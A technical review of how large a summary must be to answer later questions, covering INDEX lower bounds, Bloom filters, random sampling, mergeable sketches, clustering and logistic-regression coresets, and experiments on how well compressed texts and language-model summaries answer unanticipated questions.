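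Selecting can take more space than rewriting even when the question is known. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this for the question of which of n items are present, where writing out one item takes log2(n) bits. A written message needs only n bits, one for each item. A selector that must always be right can need n·log2(n) bits, because it can represent a set only by keeping items from it. It must keep nothing for the empty set, so it must keep the item in a one-item set to tell the two apart. For a two-item set it must keep both items, because every smaller selection already represents another set, and the same reasoning applies up to the full set. With 1,024 items, the selector may need 10,240 bits, while a written message needs 1,024. How large the gap can be for other families of questions is an open problem.

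The theorem covers a single round of summarising. An agent in a long session summarises its own earlier summaries, and each round can only lose more information. Nobody has yet worked out how quickly the errors grow. The theorem also assumes that whoever asks the question has not seen the summary.

### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues used their theorem to evaluate a commercial product, Anthropic's compaction endpoint, which replaces a long conversation with a summary written by the model. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8. They told the summariser that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. The summariser therefore knew the exact question family but not the particular address.

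They then asked 200 questions, half about addresses on the list and half about other addresses from the same dataset, and ran the whole test three times. The summaries were about 14 kilobits, or roughly 1,800 characters.

| What the model had when answering | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The summary, in three runs | 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555 |
| A Bloom filter of the same size (calculated) | about a third |
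| The full list | 0.02 |
| Nothing (guessing at random) | 0.5 |

With 200 questions, chance can easily move an error rate by three or four percentage points, so the three runs are indistinguishable from guessing. The low error rate with the full list shows that the model could do the task and that the summary had lost the information. Some loss was unavoidable in a summary of that size. The lowest possible error rate is about 26% for a summary that never misses a listed address, and Guo and Li's formula implies that allowing some misses could lower it to about 22%. Those minimums apply to addresses with no pattern, and real addresses should be easier to compress because they share domains and other parts.

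The summaries described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about hockey in Montreal, with the suggestion that each new address be judged by its resemblance to them. Such a description is reasonable for a person who wants to know what the list is about, but it couldn't separate listed addresses from absent ones, because both came from the same dataset and looked much the same. Quoting addresses would hardly have helped either, because 14 kilobits holds only about 29 of the 15,000. Doing better than guessing required an unreadable code such as a Bloom filter, and building one means computing hash functions for every address.

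Tirmazi and colleagues stress that they tested only one model, through one endpoint, on one kind of question, and that another prompt or a later version might do better. They suggest giving the model a tool that maintains a sketch outside the conversation. A sketch is a small data structure for answering one family of questions. It is unknown whether a model could reliably decode a sketch from its own context.

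### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A false-positive rate of 1% applies to questions chosen without knowledge of the summary's random choices. In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, Naor and Yogev (2014) study an asker who can't see the filter but chooses each question after learning the previous answers. In their example, a mail system stores its list of approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer can open accounts, see which ones get through, and use the results to find many more addresses that the filter wrongly accepts.

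Protecting against this takes little extra space. Naor and Yogev construct a filter that withstands t such questions, even from an asker with unlimited computing power, using a number of bits proportional to N·log2(1/ε) + t. If the asker's computing power is limited, an ordinary filter is enough if all identifiers are scrambled with a secret key before they enter it, and only the key takes extra space. This method relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Naor and Yogev prove that if no such functions exist, no filter much smaller than the exact list can be safe in this sense.

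Neither method protects against an asker who can read the summary and knows the key. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that person can find an absent account that produces a false yes after trying about 100. A combiner that reads the chunk summaries and then chooses its own follow-up questions could do the same, although it has no reason to look for false positives. The exact 31,471-bit summary is safe even against these askers because it has no false positives.

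### Redundant texts and predictable questions

Real text is more predictable than random bits, so a combiner can use its patterns to fill in much of what a summary leaves out. The bounds can account for this. Hu and colleagues' argument shows that a summary for n yes-or-no questions needs at least the entropy of the answers minus n·H(δ), where δ is the error rate. Suppose a chunk settles 1,000 independent questions and the answer to each is yes only 10% of the time. The answers then have an entropy of 469 bits instead of 1,000, and at an error rate of 1% the minimum summary size falls from 919 bits to 388. At an error rate of 10% it falls to zero, because a combiner that always answers no is right 90% of the time. However, that combiner misses every yes, and those may be the answers an auditor cares about.

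Patterns in the data save less memory when the wrong answers share them. Guo and Li trained a small language model to recognise 10,000 items, using random 13-digit numbers in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. ISBNs have a regular structure, and the model had already learned from a great deal of text, but the false ISBNs in the test had realistic publisher codes. The model needed about as much memory per ISBN as per random number, 14–22% above the theoretical minimum in both cases.

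The formulas for the log give the same result. If every identifier begins with the same 20 bits, the exact summary shrinks from 31,471 bits to 11,470. The approximate summary still needs about 6,600 bits at 1% false positives, if the auditor asks only about accounts whose identifiers begin with those bits. Its size depends on the number of accounts in the chunk and the error rate, and hardly at all on the number of possible identifiers.

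The other half of the objection is that people mostly ask predictable questions. This can save much more space, because a writer who knows which questions are likely can give them most of the space. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives a version of the INDEX bound in which each question has its own error rate δ, and the minimum size in bits is the sum of 1 − H(δ) over all the questions. Take 1,000 independent yes-or-no details, of which 100 attract 95% of the questions. A summary with an error rate of 1% on those 100 and 40% on the other 900 needs only about 118 bits, compared with 919 for 1% on everything. Its average error over the questions asked is 3%, but its answers about the other 900 details are only slightly better than chance.

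Something similar happens with agents that summarise their own work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that no other compaction method consistently beat the default, in which the model summarises what it has done so far. Even saving the complete earlier context to a file brought no consistent gain. A summariser can expect most of an agent's next questions, because they are about its goal and progress, and the agent can look up much of the rest in its working files. Rules that exist only in the conversation are not in those files. If a user says at the start that the agent must not contact customers, and the summary leaves this out, the omission may cause no trouble for hours, until the rule matters.

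## Which kinds of unknown question can a small summary serve?

The auditor's other question, what share of entries have property P, is much easier to prepare for than the search for an account. A random sample of entries gives a good estimate for almost any P, and the sample doesn't need to be larger for a longer log.

### Shares from a random sample

Suppose a reader draws m entries at random, and the combiner takes the share of the sample with property P as its estimate for the whole log. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, says that the estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). If the auditor may ask about any property in a family Q, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most |Q| times as large, where |Q| is the number of properties. Keeping that chance below δ takes

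m = ln(2|Q|/δ) / (2ε²)

entries. With ε at 5 percentage points and δ at 1%, that is 1,060 entries for one property and 3,823 for a million. This is a "for all" guarantee, so 99 times in 100 all million estimates are right at once. The length of the log does not appear in the formula.

With a budget of 100 tokens, each of the 64 chunk readers can supply 42 identifiers to the sample, for a total of 2,688. That is enough to estimate any one share to within 3.1 percentage points, or a million shares at once to within 6.0 points each. The same 42 identifiers per chunk were nearly useless for looking up accounts.

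A small summary can serve even an infinite family of questions if the family has a low VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of entries from which the questions can pick out every possible subset. Ranges such as "identifiers from a to b" have a VC dimension of 2, because a range can pick out any subset of two entries but can't pick out the outer two of three without the middle one. In *Mergeable Summaries*, Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues cite a sample size proportional to (ν + log(1/δ))/ε² for a family of VC dimension ν.

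### Rare entries

The sample fails if the auditor asks whether even one entry has property P. When exactly one of the 64,000 entries has it, a sample of 3,823 includes that entry only 6% of the time. For a 99% chance of including it, the sample would have to contain 99% of the log. If the sample misses the entry, the estimated share of 0% is still accurate, but the auditor can't use it to determine whether any entry has P.

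If about 75 entries have a property chosen beforehand, the same sample has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them. A sample with no examples is therefore good evidence that the property is uncommon, but very weak evidence that it never occurs.

The difference comes from how the guarantee measures error. An additive guarantee allows an error of, say, 5% of all entries. A relative guarantee allows 5% of the true count, which would settle the auditor's question, because the only number within 5% of zero is zero. Cormode, Karnin and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles*, point out that sampling cannot give a relative guarantee for counts that are small compared with the whole.

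### Summaries that can be merged

For known questions such as a count or a maximum, merging summaries in a tree adds no error, but an approximate summary might get less accurate with every merge. Agarwal and colleagues call a type of summary mergeable if any two summaries with error at most ε can be combined into one that covers both sets of data, still has error at most ε, and is no larger than the size allowed for a summary of the combined data. These limits then hold for a merge tree of any shape, even if the shape isn't known in advance.

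Random samples are mergeable, but not all summaries are. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (Gan, Ding and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a histogram that divides values into ranges containing equal numbers of entries. If the ranges in two such histograms overlap, combining the histograms accurately requires going back to the data.

The Misra–Gries algorithm is a mergeable summary for finding frequent items. Suppose each entry also names the bank branch that handled a payment, and the auditor may ask how many payments any given branch handled. The writer keeps at most k counters, each assigned to one branch, and goes through the entries one at a time:

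- If the entry's branch has a counter, add 1 to it.
- If it has none and fewer than k counters are in use, start one at 1.
- If all k counters belong to other branches, subtract 1 from each, delete any that reach zero, and discard the entry.

The estimate for a branch is its counter, or zero if it has none, and it is never too high. Anderson, Bevin and colleagues (2017), in *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams*, give a short proof that after n entries it is too low by at most n/(k + 1). Each round of subtraction cancels k + 1 entries from different branches, namely the new entry and one from each of the k counters. There are therefore at most n/(k + 1) rounds, and each lowers a branch's estimate by at most one. If the remaining counters add up to c, only n − c entries have been cancelled, so the error is at most (n − c)/(k + 1).

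To merge two summaries, the combiner adds the counters for matching branches, which may leave up to 2k counters. It then finds the (k + 1)th largest counter, subtracts its value from all of them, and deletes any that are no longer positive.

The table shows an example with k = 2. The first chunk lists payments at branches A, B, A, C, A, A, B, D, A, and the second lists B, B, E, B, A, B, E, E, B.

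| Branch | Counter, chunk 1 | Counter, chunk 2 | Sum | After subtracting 2 | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | – | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| B | – | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| C | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| D | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| E | – | 2 | 2 | – | 3 |

The merged counters add up to 3, so no estimate can be too low by more than (18 − 3)/3 = 5. The estimates for A and B are each too low by exactly 5.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this bound still holds after every merge. Adding the counters adds the two error bounds, which gives (n − c)/(k + 1) for the combined data. Subtracting a value t from the counters then lowers any estimate by at most t. At least k + 1 counters were t or larger, so the total c of all counters falls by at least (k + 1)t, and the bound (n − c)/(k + 1) rises by at least t. The error therefore stays within the bound.

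The estimates are more accurate when the data are uneven. Anderson and colleagues cite a stronger bound for a reader who reads all the data in one pass. If ten branches handle 90% of the payments, 53 counters are enough to estimate every branch's share to within 0.23 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for arbitrary data.

### Quantiles and distinct accounts

A quantile sketch estimates how many values are at or below any given x, so it also gives the median and other percentiles. An exact summary for the median payment takes 1,994 bits per chunk. Agarwal and colleagues describe an approximate summary that is simple to merge. To merge two summaries that represent equally many payments, the combiner sorts all their values into one list and keeps every other value, tossing a coin to decide whether to start with the first or the second. Each remaining value then stands for twice as many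 payments as before.

For any x, if an even number of values in the list are at or below x, exactly half of them remain, and doubling their weight makes up for the loss. If the number is odd, the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the weight of one value. Errors from different merges therefore tend to cancel, and most of the uncertainty comes from the last few merges, so a deep tree adds little error.

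Suppose each summary holds a list of 125 payments, at 10 bits each. A chunk of 1,000 payments starts out as eight of these lists, and the whole log starts out as 512. After nine rounds of merging, one list of 125 payments remains, and each payment in it represents 512 payments from the log.

Readers can estimate how many different accounts the log contains by extending the method that keeps the smallest random number, or hash value. Each reader keeps the 42 accounts with the smallest hash values, and if the largest of those values is v, the estimate is 41/v. To merge two lists, the combiner pools them, removes duplicates and again keeps the 42 smallest, which gives exactly the list that one reader of all the data would have kept. Those accounts are also a random sample of the different accounts in the log, so the share of them with any given property is an estimate of the share among all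 accounts.

The next table gives the guarantees for the whole log when the combiner has only the summary at the top of the tree, which has a budget of 1,700 bits. A branch counter takes 32 bits, 16 for the branch's code and 16 for the count.

| Summary | Question family | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 42 random identifiers | What share of entries have property P? | within 25 points, with 99% probability for each P |
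| 53 branch counters | What share of payments did branch b handle? | at most 1.9 points too low, always and for every b |
| 125 weighted payments | What share of payments were at most x? | within 1.8 points, with 99% probability for each x |
| 42 accounts with the smallest hash values | How many different accounts are there? | typically within 16% |

A random sample of 125 payments would guarantee an answer to the third question only to within 15 points. The more specialised summaries are much more accurate in the same space, but they answer fewer kinds of question. *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability* (Domes and Veselý, 2026) reports that the best mergeable quantile sketches with additive error ε store a number of values proportional to 1/ε, whereas a random sample needs a number proportional to 1/ε².

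Some sketches work well in practice without such a strong guarantee. Gan and colleagues designed a 200-byte (1,600-bit) sketch that would also fit the budget. It stores the minimum, maximum and count of the values, along with averages of their powers and of the powers of their logarithms. On real datasets its rank error was typically below 1%, but it is less accurate when values cluster at a few discrete amounts.

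An additive error in rank can be misleading at extreme percentiles. Cormode and colleagues cite web response times in which the 98.5th percentile was 2 seconds and the 99.5th was 20, so an error of one percentage point in rank could change the answer tenfold. A sketch that instead guarantees a relative error of ε has to keep roughly the 1/ε most extreme values exactly, every other one of the next 2/ε, every fourth of the next 4/ε, and so on. Its size therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Domes and Veselý's sketch is close to the smallest possible for this guarantee and is fully mergeable.

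With such a sketch, the auditor could tell for certain whether any payment was above a very high threshold. A small summary can therefore preserve some rare entries, provided its writer knows in advance which ones will matter. The writer can easily recognise the largest payments while reading, but can't tell which account will come under suspicion next year.

### Coresets

Some later questions propose a solution and ask how good it would be. Suppose each entry also records where the payment took place, and the bank wants to evaluate any plan for k service points. In k-means clustering, the cost of a set C of k centres is the sum, over all data points, of the squared distance to the nearest centre. A coreset is a small set of weighted points S that gives nearly the same cost as the full data X for every possible choice of centres:

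(1 − ε)·cost(X, C) ≤ cost(S, C) ≤ (1 + ε)·cost(X, C) for every C with k centres.

A point with weight 50 counts as 50 payments. Because the guarantee covers every choice of centres, the bank can also search for the best plan using only the coreset.

A uniform random sample can fail badly. Suppose all but ten of the 64,000 payments took place in one city, and the other ten in a town 1,000 km away. If every proposed centre is in the city, and the city's payments have an average squared distance of 10 km² from the nearest centre, the ten distant payments account for 94% of the cost. A uniform sample of 1,000 payments misses all ten about 85% of the time.

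Importance sampling deals with this by making influential points more likely to be selected. *On Coresets for Logistic Regression* (Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual version. A point's sensitivity is the largest fraction of the total cost that it can account for under any question in the family. The writer draws points with probabilities proportional to their sensitivities and weights each by the inverse of its probability, up to a constant factor, so that the estimated cost is right on average. Computing sensitivities exactly can be as hard as the original problem, but upper bounds are enough. If the bounds sum to T, the number of points needed is roughly proportional to T/ε² times the family's VC dimension, ignoring logarithms.

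Sensitivity also explains why rare entries are hard to summarize. If the auditor may ask how many entries have a property that only one entry has, that entry makes up the whole count, so its sensitivity is 1. If this is possible for every entry, the sensitivities add up to 64,000, and importance sampling is no better than keeping the whole log.

### How errors grow in a tree of coresets

Because costs add, the combined coresets of two chunks are a coreset of both chunks together, with the same error but twice the size. The standard remedy is merge-and-reduce, in which the combiner merges two coresets and then computes a coreset of the result. Each reduction can multiply the error by another factor of 1 + ε, so after t rounds of compression the cost may be too high by a factor of (1 + ε)^t.

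The table gives the worst case for the 64 chunks, assuming that a coreset's size is proportional to 1/ε².

| How the combiner reads | Rounds of compression | Largest overestimate with 5% per round | Error allowed per round for 5% overall | Size of each coreset compared with one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 chunk coresets at once | 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 time |
| Eight at a time | 3 | 16% | 1.6% | 9 times |
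| Two at a time | 7 | 41% | 0.7% | 51 times |

A shallow tree is therefore much better. Agarwal and colleagues object that this approach requires setting a limit on the number of rounds before the first summary is written. A company with 64 chunks can easily do this, but an agent that keeps summarising its own summaries may not know how long its session will last. The errors may partly cancel, as they do in the quantile sketch, but the general coreset guarantee does not cover this.

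### How large a k-means coreset must be

In the worst case, a summary for k-means needs min(k^1.5/ε², k/ε⁴) points, up to constant and logarithmic factors. *Tight Coreset Bounds for (k, z)-Clustering in Euclidean and Doubling Metrics* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) completed the proof in October. The bound does not include the number of data points or the number of dimensions.

The answer was larger than many researchers had expected. In *Towards Optimal Lower Bounds for k-median and k-means Coresets*, Cohen-Addad, Larsen and colleagues (2022) proved that some datasets need about k/ε² points and conjectured that that many points were also enough. At the time, the best construction for k-means used min(k²/ε², k/ε⁴) points.

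Their lower bound uses about k/ε² data points, each one unit from the origin along its own coordinate axis. Suppose a coreset keeps only g·k of them. Someone who has seen the coreset can divide its points into k groups of g and place a centre one unit from the origin in the average direction of each group. The squared distance from a kept point to its centre is 2 − 2/√g, while a dropped point is at squared distance 2 from every centre. Because the coreset contains only the points closer to the centres, it underestimates the cost by more than a fraction ε unless g is on the order of 1/ε².

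Huang, Li and Wu (2022), in *On Optimal Coreset Construction for Euclidean (k, z)-Clustering*, disproved the conjecture with a harder dataset. They repeated the same pattern of points in many clusters, so that a single centre could affect points in several clusters. This raised the lower bound to k/ε⁴ when ε is at least about k^(−1/4), matching the known upper bound. Hu and colleagues settled the case of smaller errors. With 100 centres and an error of 10%, the conjectured bound is 10,000 points and the true bound is 100,000, ignoring the same factors in both. The accounts log has only 64,000 entries, so the true bound would not guarantee any saving there.

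These hard datasets are carefully constructed, and ordinary data can be much easier to summarize. *When is Uniform Sampling Optimal?* (Hu, Huang and Xu, 2026) studies data drawn from k round Gaussian clusters of similar size and spread. If the data has at least about log k dimensions, a uniform sample of about k/ε² points, drawn without locating the clusters, is a coreset even when the clusters overlap.

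Adding a few more questions to the family can make the coreset larger. In *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces*, Huang, Li and Wu (2026) let the asker also ignore the b most distant points, for any b up to m. The coreset must then have at least on the order of m points. Suppose the data include a series of points, each much farther away than the last. Once the b farthest are removed, the cost depends almost entirely on the next one, and the asker can make that any of them by choosing b. The paper also proves that k-means can need about k√m/ε more points, up to a limit of k/ε⁴, than the ordinary size plus m, which researchers had conjectured would be enough.

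### Why logistic regression has no small coreset in general

Logistic regression is a common method for separating two classes of data, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. In two dimensions, the aim is to find a line with one class on each side. Each point adds ln(1 + e^(−z)) to the total loss, where z is positive if the point is on the correct side and grows with its distance from the line. A point far on the correct side adds almost nothing, a point on the line adds ln 2 (about 0.69), and a point on the wrong side adds more. The family of possible questions is "what is the total loss for this line?", with one question for every line.

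Munteanu and colleagues prove that no small coreset can work for every dataset. They show that one could be used to solve INDEX, in which a message must let its recipient recover any one of n bits:

1. Alice has the n bits. She draws an arc of a circle with n possible positions, and places a point of the first class at position j whenever bit j is 1. She also places a point at each end of the arc, whatever the bits are.
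2. She computes a coreset of her points and sends it to Bob, who wants to know bit i.
3. Bob adds one point of the second class at position i, but very slightly inside the circle.
4. If bit i is 0, Alice has no point there. Bob can draw a line that cuts his point off from all of hers, because the neighbouring points curve away from it on both sides. By making the classification ever more confident, he can bring the cost as close to zero as he likes.
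5. If bit i is 1, Alice's point lies just outside Bob's. His point is inside the triangle formed by that point and the two ends of the arc, so no line can separate it from hers. At least one point is on the wrong side or on the line, and the cost is at least ln 2.

(The published proof leaves out the two end points, but without them Bob could still separate his point from Alice's at the end of her row.)

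A coreset that gives the cost of every line to within any fixed factor would distinguish the two cases, so Bob could use it to recover any bit he chose. By the INDEX bound, it must contain a number of bits proportional to n. Each of Alice's points takes about log n bits, so the coreset needs at least on the order of n/log n points. The k-means cost is different because it usually cannot be driven to zero. In logistic regression, one point on the wrong side of the line can account for nearly the whole cost, and any of Alice's points might be that one.

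The bound depends on classes that a line could separate almost perfectly. Munteanu and colleagues define a measure μ as the largest ratio, over all lines, of the total distance of points on the correct side to the total distance of points on the wrong side. It is infinite if a line separates the classes completely, and moderate when they overlap substantially. *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (2024) reports that about μ·d/ε² sampled points are enough in d dimensions, ignoring logarithms, and uses INDEX to prove that the space must grow at least in proportion to μ·d. Not every related problem has a similar exception. *Coresets for Dependency Networks* (2017) proves by a similar reduction that Poisson regression, a method for predicting counts, has no small coreset in general.

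Restricting the questions can also help. A compressed KV cache that worked for every possible query would solve INDEX. *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* (2026) considers only queries up to a limited size and constructs a subset of the cached keys and values that works for them. The size of this subset does not depend on the number of tokens, but it grows exponentially with the limit on query size.

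### Combinations of products

Questions about shares can also require a large summary if the family contains enough combinations. Suppose a shop's database has one row per purchase and a yes-or-no column for each of 200 products. A later question asks what share of purchases included three named products. There are 1,313,400 such questions. By the sampling formula, a random sample of 3,878 rows is enough to answer them all to within 5 percentage points, with 99% probability. At 200 bits per row, the sample takes about 776,000 bits.

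Liberty and colleagues, who call such combinations itemsets, proved that for some databases no sketch can be smaller than a uniform sample, except by constant factors and factors that grow extremely slowly.

A simple version of the argument uses a database with 20 different rows, each repeated equally often. In the first 100 columns, each row is labelled by its own pair of products. The other 100 columns hold arbitrary bits. To find out whether row 7 contains product 150, the asker asks how often the two products in row 7's label are bought together with product 150. The answer is 5% of purchases if that bit is 1 and zero if it is 0. A sketch that can distinguish 5% from zero for every triple therefore reveals any of the 2,000 arbitrary bits.

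This is a question about shares, but the asker can use the combinations to pick out one cell of the table. Branch counters avoid the problem because only a few branches can each have a large share of the payments, whereas combinations overlap, so very many can be frequent at once.

### When earlier answers shape later questions

The sampling formula multiplies one question's failure probability by the number of questions, which is valid only if the set of questions was fixed without looking at the sample. Someone who has seen the sample of 3,823 entries can ask what share of the log those entries make up. The estimate from the sample would be 100%, but the true share is 6%.

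Answers can have the same effect even if the asker never sees the sample. Suppose a combiner answers from 1,060 sampled entries, enough to estimate one share to within 5 points. An asker invents 1,060 properties by tossing a coin for every identifier, so that each property applies to about half the log. The estimates come out slightly above or below 50%, and each deviation gives a little information about which identifiers are in the sample. The asker then defines one more property, which an identifier has if it falls on the overrepresented side of most of the earlier properties. About 50% of the log has this property, but the sample's estimate will be about 79%.

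An honest auditor wouldn't construct that property on purpose. But an ordinary way to search for fraud is to pick out the properties that look unusually common and combine them into a new question, which exaggerates chance features of the sample in the same way.

A larger sample can restore the guarantee. Suppose the combiner rounds each answer to one of 20 values, and the auditor's next question depends on the answers so far. After ten answers there are 20^10 (about ten trillion) possible eleventh questions, and the sample must be accurate enough for all of them. Covering every question that might come up in a session of 11 takes 7,062 entries for an error of 5 points before rounding, compared with 1,540 if the auditor had fixed the 11 questions beforehand. By this method, the required sample grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas for fixed questions it grows only with the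 logarithm of their number.

A "for all" guarantee avoids this problem. The Misra–Gries error bound is deterministic, so it holds for any sequence of questions about branches. Coresets need a "for all" guarantee because, when an algorithm searches a coreset for the best centres, each new question depends on the summary. For quantiles, Domes and Veselý show that their sketch needs only slightly more space to be accurate for all values at once than for any one value, since nearby values have nearly the same rank and only a limited number of them need checking.

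### Choosing the family in advance

The writer of one of these summaries has to decide which family the question will come from, even without knowing the question itself. The 53 branch counters leave out the size of payments, and the 125 weighted payments leave out branches. A writer who expects questions from several families can keep a summary for each. Keeping all four summaries in the table above would take 6,306 bits, or 371 tokens, for the whole log.

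A random sample is the most flexible, because the writer can draw it without knowing which properties the auditor will ask about. But it can only answer questions about shares, and only for properties that the auditor can determine from what the writer copied down. If the sample contains only identifiers, the auditor can't use it to estimate the share of payments above $500.

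## How well do shortened texts and written summaries answer later questions?

The minimum summary sizes worked out so far assume that one designer chooses both how to write the summary and how to read it. In practice, the reader is usually an existing language model built for ordinary text, so the writer can't use a private code. Researchers therefore measure how often a model answers correctly from shortened texts of various lengths.

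### Length against error

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off with two averages. A compressor shortens a text X to a text M, and a fixed language model answers a question Q from M. The right answer is Y, and d measures how far the model's answer is from Y.

- Rate: E[len(M)/len(X)], the average share of the text's length that remains.
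- Distortion: E[d(Y, the answer from M and Q)], the average error.

If d is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the distortion is the error rate. Both averages are over texts and questions from a known distribution.

The distortion-rate function D*(R) is the lowest distortion that any compressor can achieve at a rate of at most R. Nagle and colleagues express it as a linear program. For each text, they list the possible shorter texts and run the model to find the average error that each would cause. The unknowns are the probabilities with which the compressor picks each shorter text. Average length and average error are both weighted sums of these probabilities, which makes the problem linear, but it has too many unknowns to solve directly. An equivalent form, called the dual, puts a price λ on length:

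D*(R) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over m of (error(x, m) + λ·len(m)/len(x)) ] − λR }

For a given weight λ on length, each text x gets the replacement m with the lowest sum of error and weighted length, so λ is the only number left to search for. A query-aware compressor can choose a different m for each question, but a query-oblivious compressor must use the same m for all of them, so its error(x, m) is an average over all the questions.

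One of their texts is the string 1100111100. Suppose the model reads whatever it receives literally and makes no mistakes.

| Question | Right answer | Shortest text that gives it | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many 1s are there? | 6 | 111111 | 6 |
| How many times does the string switch between 0 and 1? | 3 | 1010 | 4 |
| Either of these | 6 or 3 | 11011110 | 8 |

If someone might also ask for the number of 0s, the compressor can't shorten the string, because it has to keep all ten symbols, the six 1s and the four 0s. A purpose-built code could be shorter, but the model couldn't interpret it.

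The example also shows why a query-aware compressor should vary its budget. If half the questions are about 1s and half about switches, an average of five symbols is enough to answer every question correctly. A compressor that had to use exactly five symbols each time would always get the number of 1s wrong.

### Six methods and seven questions

Nagle and colleagues used random strings of 4 to 10 bits, in which each bit had a 90% chance of repeating the previous one. The questions covered the two counts, the number of switches, the parity, the longest run, the next bit, and whether the string was a palindrome. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer from full strings, then tested six ways of deleting bits.

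Only one of the six, their own Adaptive QuerySelect, did better than the best possible query-oblivious compressor. It is a version of an earlier method, LLMLingua-2, in which a small model estimates how likely each token is to be worth keeping. Unlike LLMLingua-2, Adaptive QuerySelect takes the question as input. It keeps every token whose estimate is above a threshold, so the length of the shortened text varies from one question to the next. A version that had the question but kept a fixed share of the tokens beat LLMLingua-2 but not the query-oblivious limit.

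Some methods did well on the number of switches without seeing the question. They keep the symbols that are hardest for a language model to predict, which in these strings are the switches. A query-oblivious compressor can succeed when the unpredictable parts of a text are also the parts people ask about.

The methods did worse on ordinary language. With ten sentences of up to 15 tokens and four questions about each, every method fell well short of even the query-oblivious limit. The best possible deletions gave better answers than the full sentences, with about 70% fewer tokens when the compressor knew the question and 40% fewer when it didn't. These limits probably overstate how well an ideal compressor would do, because a 15-token sentence has 32,768 possible deletions and the calculation uses whichever one happened to produce the best answers from this model.

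All these methods delete tokens, which isn't how people summarise. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) develops a similar theory for written summaries, and points out that deletion may suit the shortening of a model's input but doesn't cover summarisation in general. A practical version comes from Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*. They break a text into separate statements, write questions that each statement answers, and count how many questions a summary fails to answer. Their ideal curve assumes that the writer includes the shortest statements first. If five statements have 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20 words, a summary that covers three of them needs at least 24 words. (A writer who merges statements could do a little better.)

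A language model writes the questions for this measure from its own summaries of passages of up to 200 words. If a summary leaves out a detail, no question will test for it, so the measure works better for main points than for rare facts.

### One known question and many later ones

A more direct test uses questions that people wrote about the full text. Yao and colleagues' Pushkin example showed how selecting sentences for one question can remove the evidence for another. They ran the same comparison on whole collections of texts, in which each text has several questions and annotators have marked the sentences containing the evidence for each one. The compressor sees one question, and a model then answers that question and all the others from the shortened text. The researchers compared each method with random deletion at the same budget.

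Their main collection is 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, each 6 to 20 sentences long, with about ten later questions per paragraph. Each question comes with several candidate answers, and the reader, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, judges whether each is correct. It is right 88.2% of the time with the full paragraph. Rejecting every candidate would score 55.6%, so the useful range is only about 33 percentage points.

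The same model selects sentences by estimating whether each one is necessary for the known question. At 25% of the tokens, this gives 78.7% accuracy on that question, 11.4 points more than random deletion. On later questions it scores 67.9%, against 68.3% for random deletion, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +0.6 points. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed which question was known and when they used another model as the reader.

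The average for later questions combines a gain on some with a loss on others. About a third of them share at least one evidence sentence with the known question, and selection raises accuracy on these by 4.3 points. It lowers accuracy on the rest by 2.9 points, because the sentences it keeps for the known question leave less room for the evidence the other questions need. The shortened text retains only 18% of that evidence, compared with 25% under random deletion.

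Yao and colleagues also tested whether the missing evidence caused the errors. They put deleted evidence back into some texts and added the same number of irrelevant sentences to others. Restoring all of a question's evidence corrected 86% of the answers that selection had made wrong, while adding irrelevant sentences corrected 21%.

Telling the model to keep the sentences that a reader was "likely to be asked about later" worked no better for later questions than random deletion.

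### Written summaries

Yao and colleagues also had two models, qwen3.8-flash and gpt-6.1-sol, write summaries of the MultiRC paragraphs at the same 25% budget. Each model wrote one summary for the known question and one for a reader whose questions were not yet known. Of their tests, this is the closest to chunk-by-chunk reading, although each text is a single paragraph.

| Text given to the reader | Accuracy on the known question | Accuracy on later questions |
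|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Sentences selected for the known question | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| Words selected without a question (LLMLingua-2) | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| General summary by qwen3.8-flash | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| General summary by gpt-6.1-sol | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| Summary for the known question by qwen3.8-flash | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| Summary for the known question by gpt-6.1-sol | 89.2% | 69.1% |

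The summaries written for the known question work about as well for that question as the full paragraph, which scores 89%. On later questions, one of them is 2.9 points worse than random sentences, and the other is not detectably different from random sentences. The general summaries beat random sentences on later questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points, which is only about 40% and 55% of the gap between random sentences and the full text.

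With gpt-6.1-sol, choosing the general summary loses 10.3 points on the known question and gains 10.2 on each later one. The general summary therefore gives more right answers in total when there are at least two later questions. The same is true for qwen3.8-flash, which loses 13.1 points and gains 10.7.

The two models' summaries are hard to compare because they used different amounts of space. The summaries that qwen3.8-flash wrote for the known question filled only 70% of the budget on average, so some of the loss on later questions may come from stopping early. About three quarters of gpt-6.1-sol's general summaries were too long and the researchers cut off the ends, so a model that kept to the limit might have done better.

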